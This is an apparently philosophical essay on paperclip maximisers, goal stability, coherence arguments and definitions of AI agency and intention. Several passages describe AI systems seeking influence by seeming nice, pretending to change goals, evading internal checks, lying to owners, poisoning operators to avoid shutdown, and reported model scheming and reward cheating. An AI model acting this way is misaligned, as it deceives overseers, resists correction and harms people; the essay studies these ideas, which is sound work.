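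He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly what people want before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if it still understood the intended goal imperfectly by then, seeking a little more influence would improve its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. Influence-seeking would then be hard to remove, because if people gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence.

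Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, partly because a wide variety of goals would lead to it. His argument therefore covers agents that want influence as a means as well as those that want it for itself. It supports instrumental convergence more than the idea that power maximisers will replace paperclip maximisers.

### Means that become ends

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro drew up a list of instrumental drives much like Bostrom's, and the English philosopher Nick Land makes the stronger claim that these drives are the only real purposes. In a passage reproduced in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), he writes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." For example, people enjoy sweet food for its own sake because sugar helped their ancestors survive.

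This may well be true of everything evolution has produced, but it doesn't show that final goals tend towards power. Parents' love for their children presumably arose because it helped to spread their genes. But a parent who would die for a child doesn't love the child as a means to anything. Once a means becomes an end, it can stop serving its original purpose, as the taste for sugar does where sugar is cheap. Designers may also be able to give machines goals that evolution would never produce.

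Land's version of Gandhi's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, because a better mind would solve any problem better, including the problem of what to value.

A paperclip maximiser would treat this pill as a gamble. Suppose that after taking the pill, it would make ten times as many paperclips if it still wanted them and none if it didn't. It would take the pill only if it thought it had more than a 10% chance of keeping its goal. It could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, an option Land leaves out.

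### Five burdens on a paperclip maximiser

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) turns Land's view into an argument about competition. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence needn't be kind to anyone. It denies that we should expect such a goal to last, because an agent that kept it would have to do five things:

1. learn enough science, economics and strategy to defeat everyone else
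2. keep the concept of a paperclip coherent while its understanding of the world changed
3. go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired the goal by accident
4. resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
5. defend its share of the universe against rivals that pursue general capability directly

Several of these objections are weaker than they seem. A power maximiser would have to learn science and strategy, just as a paperclip maximiser would. If a paperclip maximiser discovered that its goal arose by accident, or could adopt more adaptive motives, it would have no more reason to change its goal than it has to start wanting staples.

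The agent still has to keep the concept usable, and it could lose to a rival that doesn't have to do this work. But a power maximiser also has to decide what counts as control, and whether a copy, a successor or a half-loyal ally counts as itself. The essay favours another goal, intelligence, as the one that would win, though an agent that wanted intelligence above all would also need a great deal of power.

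The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and hoard computers first, then make its paperclips later. As in the earlier example of the doubling units, it would behave like a power maximiser until near the end. Whether the small remaining disadvantage matters depends on what kind it is.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a power maximiser start with equal resources, which double in each period. The paperclip maximiser uses 1% of what it has at the start of each period to guard its goal, and the power maximiser uses nothing for this. The paperclip maximiser has about 90% as much as the power maximiser after 10 periods, about 37% after 100, and less than a twenty-thousandth after 1,000. If it instead uses a fixed amount each period, equal to 1% of its initial resources, it never falls more than 2% behind.

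Storing a definition of "paperclip" seems to take a roughly fixed amount of resources, while checking that every new machine pursues the goal seems to take resources roughly in proportion to the number of machines. But a power maximiser would have to make these checks too, because a machine that sought power for itself would be a rival.

The essay answers that the "for now" reply explains why the agent would act curious and pursue resources, but doesn't show that its motives would survive unforeseen changes. As weak evidence that they wouldn't, the essay points to humans, whose urge to explore the next valley has led them to map the radiation left over from the early universe. Human goals have changed as people have learned more, but people also came to care about abstract mathematics, animal welfare and fictional characters, none of which is an obvious step towards power.

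A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* questions whether competition favours intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it. Competition might likewise favour huge numbers of simple agents over a few clever ones in a world of programs that need few resources and copy quickly. A reply says that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

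### After the competition ends

An agent with a pointless goal might need to defeat its rivals only once. If a paperclip maximiser got far enough ahead to disable them all, its goal would no longer have to give it any advantage. The essay concedes that this is the strongest objection to its argument, but answers that a sole ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. This is true, but the ruler could value intelligence for these purposes and still ultimately want only paperclips.

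A different answer is that the competition would continue inside the winner. Land uses the name Pythia for the superior intelligence that he thinks every other aim leads to. Some of his readers, who dread this outcome, argue that even an agent with no rivals could decay into a pure power-seeker. A paperclip maximiser that spanned many star systems would have countless parts that could plan. If one of them came to care more about spreading itself than about paperclips, it would take resources from the parts that didn't, as a cancer does in a body.

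The agent could defend itself by comparing its parts with clean backups and replacing any that had changed. If one check misses a corrupted part one time in a thousand, three independent checks all miss it one time in a billion. But the checks stop being independent once a corrupted part understands them well enough to evade all three. Christiano similarly argues that what he calls "immune systems" work only while they have some advantage in knowledge over whatever they are suppressing. A superintelligence that took the problem seriously from the start might keep that advantage, but nobody has shown whether it could do so for billions of years.

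### Changing a goal to win trust

Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser gave up its goal because a stronger agent threatened it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that ordinary bargaining could have a similar effect.

In their story, a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. They would know that it had no reason to keep a promise to look after them once it was safe, so it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to their wishes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving with its old goal and would then make a million paperclips, for an expected total of 100,000. If the programmers would leave the rewritten agent running and it would make 400,000, rewriting is the better choice under the old goal.

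Later it extends its concern to the rest of humanity, because people outside the circle would rightly fear it. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would usually have to hold for an agent to change its goal. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. If they couldn't, the agent would do better to keep its goal and pretend to have changed it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents to make their code easier to inspect, and to search themselves for hidden programs that would restore an old goal.

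An agent can end up opposing its original goal in this way. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both objects equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Peace would allow so many more thumbtacks that both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, after two changes that each looked like an improvement at the time. It could have protected itself by making the first change on the condition that no later change could make things worse by its original goal, although its allies would then have trusted it less.

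How much an agent would change its goals depends on its rivals. If it is by far the most powerful agent, Miller and colleagues think it can keep any goal. With a few serious rivals, it would probably make some changes. If many equally advanced agents are struggling to survive and can't agree to limit the competition, each gains a little by giving slightly more weight than its neighbours to being a good ally or a bad target for blackmail. The survivors would give almost no weight to anything else, just as competition leaves firms in perfectly competitive markets with no profit.

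This is a strong argument that a paperclip goal might not last among equals, but it doesn't favour a pure power maximiser. An agent that wanted only its own control would break a promise whenever that gave it more control, so others would have the same reason to distrust it. On this argument, the goal that survives is closer to reliable cooperation for the sake of survival. A pain maximiser would be under more pressure to change than either, since anyone who cared about suffering would demand that change before dealing with it.

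Miller and colleagues describe their examples as a violation of "strong" orthogonality, but other writers use that word for different claims.

| Source | Weaker claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | some possible agent pursues the goal | the goal needn't make that agent any less efficient |
| Miller and colleagues | almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in some environment | they can go together in every environment |
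| *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* | a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist | realistic training and competition would leave such a goal in place |

An agent that changes its goal to win allies is a counterexample to the stronger claim of Miller and colleagues. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim, because the same agent might have pursued paperclips with perfect efficiency if it had been alone.

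### What counts as a paperclip

A goal could also change even if the agent had no rivals. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues in her "obliqueness thesis" that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay fixed. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, which she attributes to Land, that all goals converge as intelligence increases.

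Her most persuasive argument starts from the fact that an agent has to define its goal using some set of concepts. A paperclip maximiser might at first think of the world as made of solid objects, and of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds paper together. If it then learns that a one-gram steel paperclip is about 10²² atoms, mostly iron, with no sharp boundary, it has to decide how many atoms can be missing, whether a paperclip must be large enough to hold paper, and whether something can be a paperclip in a universe with no paper. If only the shape matters, a million atoms might be enough, and the steel in one ordinary paperclip would make about 10¹⁶ paperclips.

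The argument from Gandhi's pill doesn't help the agent decide what counts as a paperclip, because the agent must already know that to judge a change by how many paperclips would result. Two agents that began with the same goal could decide differently and fill the universe with different objects.

This problem seems manageable for paperclips, because the new physics still predicts that wire bends and holds paper in place. An agent could keep counting whatever it would have counted before and settle borderline cases by some rule. The problem is worse when a concept turns out to match nothing. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth and then learned that the earth is round might decide to visit the poles, go into space or give up.

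Pain could be a harder case than paperclips. If scientists found that what people call suffering is many different processes, a pain maximiser would have to decide which of them its original goal referred to.

Taylor also argues that behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from values. Suppose one bet pays 30 paperclips if a coin lands heads, and another pays 20 if it lands tails. An agent that thinks the coin is fair and values all paperclips equally gives the bets expected utilities of 15 and 10. A second agent thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 but values paperclips half as much if the coin lands tails, so its expected utilities are 10 and about 6.7. The two agents rank every bet on this coin in the same order, although they disagree about both the coin's odds and the value of the paperclips.

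This shows that an observer couldn't work out the second agent's values from its bets. The agent could still have definite values, because designers who stored its probabilities and utility function separately could read the utility function directly. Taylor's argument is stronger when applied to trained agents, which may have no such separation.

Taylor thinks something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible. But her rough guess is that the relation between intelligence and values is only about 3 degrees from complete convergence. She admits that it is unclear what such a number would measure.

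### A pressure towards simple goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has described how greater intelligence might push an agent's goals towards something like paperclips. Intelligent minds explain many facts with a few principles, so greater intelligence tends to simplify how an agent represents the world. An agent also represents its goals, and Ngo sees no sharp distinction between a goal and a belief that something would be good. If greater intelligence simplifies goals too, a very intelligent agent might end up with an extremely simple one, such as repeating one tiny pattern of matter everywhere (the molecular squiggles that Yudkowsky had in mind).

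Ngo later qualified the argument. He expects intelligence to make an agent's ideas more systematic, but not necessarily fewer. For example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers the facts about particular animals, because it is useful to have them ready, and the theory organises them. Ngo also expects agents to resist large changes to their goals, even if this makes them somewhat less intelligent.

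Critics object that a simpler description needn't mean a different goal. Suppose a machine's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When it learns the concept of an even number, it can state the goal more briefly, but it will pick the same numbers. They also point out that dogs seem to have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms, and people more complicated goals than dogs. Ngo replies that not every goal translates so easily. If an agent wanted to reach the edge of the earth, that goal would be very complicated to preserve exactly once it learned that the earth is round, so the agent would probably replace it with something simpler that fitted what it now knew.

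Ngo and Land both argue that intelligence reshapes goals, but their arguments lead to nearly opposite results. Land expects an agent that never stops improving itself, while Ngo's reasoning leads to one that covers the universe with a pattern no more interesting than a paperclip. So even if goals change as minds grow, that is no good reason to think they change into a desire for power.

### Goals in present language models

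*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results that would count against its argument. One would be increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. Another would be agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beating agents that optimise for intelligence.

Existing language models are poorly suited to such tests because they often don't have a single goal to keep. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations involving animals and to protect its own harmlessness in some others, but rarely schemed otherwise. Anthropic researchers also produced a model that aimed to cheat its reward system in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Such systems also don't reliably defend what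 they have learned. OpenAI's researchers, for example, easily removed a model's malice.

If a language model loses a goal after a little more training, that shows training can produce systems very unlike an ideal paperclip maximiser. But it gives almost no evidence about whether an ideal maximiser, once it existed, would keep wanting paperclips.

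## What makes an optimiser an agent?

A rock lying on a hillside maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every possible history of the world in which the rock does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. The rock lies still all day, which scores 1, and no other behaviour could have scored more. We can construct the same kind of function for a falling stone, a sleeping cat or a robot whose motors follow a random number generator. A paperclip maximiser maximises both a function of this kind, which gives the top score to whatever it happens to do, and the one that counts paperclips.

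Maximising utility therefore can't by itself make something an agent. Requiring the function to score only states of the world, not actions, doesn't help, because the rock still maximises a function that gives 1 to every state in which the rock is where it is. Requiring a simple function doesn't help either, because a falling stone behaves as if it were minimising its height, which is at least as simple as maximising paperclips.

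A paperclip maximiser's utility function helps predict its behaviour, unlike a rock's. Someone who knows only that the machine's function counts paperclips can guess what it will do with a lorryload of steel. Nobody can write down the rock's function without first finding out what the rock does.

### Money pumps

Many writers on AI expect very capable systems to act like expected-utility maximisers, because others could exploit a system that didn't. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts a friend's offers to swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. The person ends up with mushroom again and a penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades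 a money pump. Anyone who ranked the three toppings consistently, in whatever order, would have avoided it.

Decision theorists have proved that an agent will choose as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: given any two prospects, it prefers one of them or is indifferent
- transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough
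- independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical

Someone who prefers pizza A to pizza B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. Some argue that anyone who violates any of these axioms can be money-pumped, meaning led through a series of trades that is sure to lose them money. If advanced AI would never fall for money pumps, they conclude, it would behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both premises and adds that the conclusion would tell us nothing.

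Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of C, however small, would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be odd, but the penny buys a lower risk of C, so the agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss. Elliott Thornley goes further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). People in AI safety often say that theorems show an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another it could have chosen, and Thornley denies that any theorem shows this. He and Bales disagree about completeness, for which Bales suspects that a money pump does work.

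Bales also doubts that competition removes every weakness of this kind. Company boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle, yet boards in highly competitive industries still vote. To exploit this, someone would have to know about the cycle and be able to offer the right trades. Someone that determined could lie to the agent or threaten it instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Working out the expected utility of every option can also take an impossible amount of computing, and removing cycles takes effort that could go into, say, understanding the stock market.

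Someone who keeps paying to switch pizzas might still be maximising expected utility. They may have wanted pineapple at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that, and thought each worth the price. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so learning that an AI will maximise some utility function doesn't rule out anything it might do.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that a money pump works only on something that already wants things. Nobody can exploit the robot with random motors this way, since it has no preferences to trade on. He also asks readers to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI foresees every result of its actions. In that world the four conditions require little more than transitivity, which keeps preferences from forming a cycle. If an AI would be dangerous there, the danger can hardly follow from transitivity alone.

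One reply is that developers usually train AI on tasks where outcomes determine the score, and such training would weed out a system that ran in circles. This is a good reason to expect AI that cares about outcomes, but it rests on how people train AI and doesn't need the money-pump arguments. Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a more modest claim, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Bales similarly expects some pressure on AI to resemble an expected-utility maximiser, mostly where exploitation is a real risk.

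Coherence matters more once an agent has a goal. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. With $1,000,000, the administrator can buy a liver transplant that saves one child, or ten dialysis machines at $100,000 each. If each machine would save three people, choosing the transplant saves 29 fewer people. The argument shows how the administrator should spend the money, but it can't show that anyone must want to save lives.

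An agent also doesn't have to be coherent. People break the four conditions, and Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to meeting them than people do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies, are agents, and a company doesn't stop being one whenever its board votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### From a thermostat to a maximiser

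LessWrong describes the paperclip maximiser as "simply an optimization process", but some things that optimise do little else. Another LessWrong post, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, asks how a tool ordered to optimise a utility function differs from an agent with the same function. Three devices help to answer this question.

A thermostat turns on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a set temperature. It has no model of the room and considers no alternatives. If sunlight falls on the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cold.

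The next device is a design program. A user asks it for the factory design that would produce the most paperclips, and it uses a model of machines and materials to search through millions of designs and print the best one. It is a far more powerful optimiser than the thermostat, but it does not act on the design it finds.

The paperclip maximiser also has a model and searches, but it searches through its own actions and scores them by how many paperclips would actually result. This difference matters more than the ability to move things physically. Suppose design A would make 1,000,000 paperclips a day and design B 900,000, but A is so complicated that the owner has only a 10% chance of building it, compared with 80% for B. The program prints A because A would make more paperclips if built. A paperclip maximiser that could only print would print B, because the expected output is 0.8 × 900,000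 = 720,000 paperclips a day, compared with 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 for A. It might also lie about B to raise the owner's chance of building it above 80%.

| | Has a model of the world | Searches | Acts on the result | Scores real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat | no | no | yes | no |
| design program | yes | yes | no | no |
| design program connected to a factory | yes | yes | yes | no |
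| paperclip maximiser | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The third row is a program that builds whichever design scores highest. It could do a lot of damage, for instance if that design used the town's whole water supply. But it searches only over designs, so it would have no plan for dealing with an owner who tried to switch it off. Its score also counts simulated paperclips. If a bug in the simulation let a gram of steel make a tonne of paperclips, the program would choose a design that used the bug and get a record score. A paperclip maximiser that discovered the bug would want to fix it, because an inaccurate simulation leads to fewer real paperclips.

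A program that can only print designs can still affect the world through its owner. If the owner builds every design without understanding it, the program in effect determines what gets built. A program that cared about real paperclips would also have a reason to choose its words for their effect on the owner, so restricting it to printing wouldn't make it a mere tool.

### Usefulness as a test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. Taking this "intentional stance" means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. On Dennett's view, if the predictions succeed, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires inside.

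This excludes the rock, because saying that it wants to lie still adds nothing to saying that it will lie still. By contrast, someone playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves from the electronics, and does much better by assuming that it wants to win. *Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behavior*, a reply to Shah, makes a similar point about utility functions. It accepts that any system can be modelled as a maximiser and asks when such a model is useful.

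The test depends on who is predicting. A being that could compute the movement of every electron would gain nothing by thinking of the chess program as wanting to win, even though the program would be the same. Richard Ngo points out a more practical difficulty. People apply the stance successfully because they already know roughly the goals of other people and familiar machines, but with a new kind of AI, they are still trying to find out what its goals are.

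MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a candidate goal and build a model of how something would behave if it pursued that goal, allowing for any level of skill. They then measure how much better this model predicts the actual behaviour than random guessing does. For a single choice, the score is

Σ p(a) × ln(m(a) / r(a))

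where p(a) is how often the system takes action a, m(a) is the probability that the best-fitting model gives to a, and r(a) is the probability under random choice. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score for wanting cheese is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

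Doubling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because it only changes the units. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted from the cheese just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler measure.

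When nobody knows the goal, an observer can try a set of utility functions and take the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The rock can then qualify again, with the highest possible score, if the set includes the function that rewards it for whatever it does and the observer counts rolling away as something it might have done. The score is therefore only as reliable as the choice of goals to test, and somebody has to make that choice on other grounds.

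### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by results, the rock is very good at stopping water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

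In the main example, another mouse stands on ice in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If the ice were so slippery that the mouse slipped three times out of four, the best way to reach the right-hand square would be to set off towards the left, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would do so.

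The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn from reward. The training process would produce a different system in a different world, but the finished system no longer learns, so it would behave as before if the world changed.

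This seems too strict for a system that can read. If someone tells a language model that the buttons in a game have changed places, it can press different ones without further training. The model passes the test only for changes it can learn about and understand, but the same is true of people.

The test can also show what a system is aiming at. The design program would print a different design if the price of steel in its model doubled. But it would still print design A if doing so made the owner burn down the factory. A paperclip maximiser that knew printing A would have this effect would print something else, so the program isn't aiming at real paperclips.

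Of these criteria, this one comes closest to describing what separates an agent from an object that happens to produce a result. Its weakness is that applying it requires changing the system's environment or knowing what would happen if it changed, which is easy with a mouse in a simulation but hard with a superintelligence that may guess it is being tested.

### More demanding definitions

A mouse is an agent by the causal test, but nobody fears that a mouse will take over the world. Ngo has in mind something more when he describes a goal-directed agent by six features, each a matter of degree:

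- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: effects that are far away or in the distant future make a difference to its choice
- coherence: it works as a whole towards the plan it judges best
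- flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change

A calculator probably has none of these traits. Ngo allows that a satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, since it routes drivers around traffic jams. The design program considers many options and compares their results, but it may not be aware that it exists.

A paperclip maximiser, as usually defined, has most of the six properties. It operates on an extremely large scale, because it compares outcomes over the lifetime of the universe. But the definition doesn't guarantee self-awareness. A maximiser whose model of the world left out its own computer might melt that computer down for wire, even though it was trying to make paperclips and might have been very good at it until then.

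Scale also seems unnecessary for agency. A system that wanted only a box of paperclips on its desk by Friday could plan cleverly for that and ignore everything else. Ngo notes that people aren't fully coherent, because their goals conflict, or fully consequentialist, because they often follow rules whatever the outcome. His list is more useful for judging how far an AI might go to achieve a goal than for deciding whether it has one.

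The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses two conditions in his argument that advanced AI might seek power. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if those models give a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A chess program meets something like the first condition within its game, but not the second. The design program makes plans but doesn't carry them out. The next section discusses whether carrying out a plan also requires a commitment to it, of the kind people make when they intend something.

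Strategic awareness clearly affects how dangerous an agent is, since an agent can't plan to prevent a shutdown that it can't foresee. But agency doesn't require strategic awareness, since dogs are agents and lack it. Carlsmith warns that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely reasons for arguments like his to mislead. We can avoid some of this confusion by asking separately whether a system has goals, how far they extend and how much it understands about power.

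### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They described mazes to it in text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They used ten mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and the model attempted each maze ten times, for 3,000 attempts in all.

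The model made more mistakes in bigger mazes and mazes with more walls. This alone doesn't show that it cared less about reaching the goal, since a beginner who loses every game of chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from goal-directedness by measuring what language models could do and then how fully they used those abilities. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt's team found goal-directedness to be measurably different from performance.

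Arghal and colleagues changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, whereas a system that had only memorised a sequence of moves would have failed.

Some mazes also contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts, so it could handle a simple instrumental goal. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those attempts, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key.

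The model's preference for the path with the key makes it look a little like Mill's miser, who keeps wanting money when he has nothing to buy. A more mundane explanation is that keys nearly always matter in stories and games, so a model trained on human writing predicts that they will. Either way, a system that only maximised its chance of reaching the goal would have had no reason to prefer that path.

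Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs to read information from the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the goal, and traces of plans several steps long. The model's moves mostly fitted this map. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map became less clear and the next step became clearer. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a system might act well only as a means to a later goal. An observer who could read the system's plans would have a chance of noticing this.

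These methods still require a definite goal to test. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague, there is uncertainty or several agents interact. A maze with one goal square avoids all three problems, but most tasks people give language models don't. The results are therefore good evidence that a small model can pursue a simple goal flexibly, but weak evidence about what goals, if any, the far more capable models of late 2026 pursue.

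### By accident or on purpose

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a narrow optimiser can't turn itself into a general agent by becoming more intelligent, although some writers fear that it could. On this account, a machine can correct its beliefs by observing the world, but it can't acquire new desires that way. New desires come only from desires it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

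The paper calls a desire "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, wants at most to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it. However good it became at chess, it would not move from the first desire to the second. The desire for as many paperclips as possible is already very productive, because almost anything in the world could help or hinder it. A paperclip maximiser therefore has to start out as a general agent, and according to the paper, only someone who wanted to build such an agent would be likely to do so.

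The argument counts against the idea that a machine becomes an agent simply by getting clever enough. A chess program that searches a billion times faster is still searching for chess moves. But outside influences are a large exception. The paper accepts that one of them, natural selection, produced general agents from very simple ones, though it describes this route as too slow to worry about in machines. Training is also an outside influence, and it can change a system's goals much faster than natural selection changes a species. A company that trained a system on thousands of different tasks might produce broad goals without having chosen them.

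A narrow program can also take resources without wanting them. In one reported case, programs were evolved to play noughts and crosses on a huge board, and one learned to make moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. It needed no representation of memory to do this. The program was not a general agent, but the case shows that a system without a productive desire can still cause harm.

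A much simpler reason to doubt that the argument offers any comfort is that developers in 2026 build and sell agents on purpose. The paper reports the economist Robin Hanson's opinion that general agency seemed unlikely to be explicitly built into future AI. But businesses wanted systems that can take an instruction, make a plan, use other software and keep going when something fails. In the paper's terms, a disposition to do whatever a user asks is about as productive as a desire can be. For example, it produces a desire for steel when a user asks for paperclips.

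Such an agent is still not a paperclip maximiser, because it normally stops when the task is done and will stop working on the steel if the user asks for a poem instead. But whether general agents might appear by accident now matters less than which lasting goals, if any, deliberate training gives them.

### Does it matter what the agent wants?

Paperclip, power and pain maximisers all pass the same basic tests of agency. Each would change its plans if its actions had different effects, and an observer who knew its goal could predict much of its behaviour. An agent can pass these tests without approving of its goal on reflection, though such approval may matter more for whether it has values.

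An optimiser's goal affects which of the more demanding features of agency it needs. A power maximiser needs self-awareness, because it can't score an outcome without knowing which things are under its own control. It also needs at least some strategic awareness, because it is trying to get power. A paperclip maximiser needs neither feature to want paperclips, though it would be much less effective without them. A pain maximiser has to model minds, but not necessarily its own.

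The causal test can also distinguish the three maximisers when they behave alike. Suppose all three run identical factories whose workers suffer. If a new drug removed the workers' pain without changing their output, only the pain maximiser would have a reason to withhold the drug. If the machines changed so that steel could never again be made into paperclips, the paperclip maximiser would stop hoarding steel, while a power maximiser that counted steel among its resources would continue.

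By contrast, the score that MacDermott and colleagues propose is the same for a pain maximiser and its opposite. An agent that always chose the action with the least suffering would score as high for suffering as one that always chose the action with the most, just as the mouse that fled from the cheese scored as high as the mouse that ran towards it.

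## Does a utility-maximising agent have intentions?

A paperclip maximiser that poisons its operators to stop them switching it off kills them as a means to making more paperclips. If it melts down a dam for the steel and drowns a town, it knows that people will die, but their deaths don't help it make paperclips. Most people would say that a human who did these things intended the first deaths and merely foresaw the others. To intend something is to be committed to bringing it about, as an end or as a means. Philosophers disagree about what this commitment consists of, and some of their accounts fit a maximiser much better than others.

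### Three accounts of intention

Someone can intend to write a book review next week, open the book with the intention of reviewing it, or turn its pages intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to explain what these three kinds of intention have in common.

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", meant as a request for their reason, applies to what they are doing. It applies only under some descriptions of the action. A man pumping water into a tank may also be making the pump squeak. He can say why he is pumping, but if asked why he is making the pump squeak, he may answer that he hadn't noticed. Anscombe also compared a shopper with a list to a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. As Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*,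 if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper corrects the basket, while the detective corrects his own list.

A paperclip maximiser acts to make the world match its goal, much as the shopper in Anscombe's example buys what is on his list. It revises its beliefs to match the world, as the detective following the shopper records what he buys. It also has reasons for what it does. If it melts a bridge, it does so to get steel for wire, which it needs to make paperclips, and it wants paperclips for their own sake. But Anscombe also expected agents to know what they are doing and why. A maximiser that could model its own reasoning would probably meet this condition, but one that kept no record of its reasons would not.

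The American philosopher Donald Davidson originally held that someone acts intentionally if a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes the action. If a woman raises her arm because she wants a taxi and believes that doing so will stop one, she raises it with the intention of stopping a taxi. The maximiser easily meets this condition if its utility function counts as a desire and its probabilities count as beliefs, because together they determine what it does.

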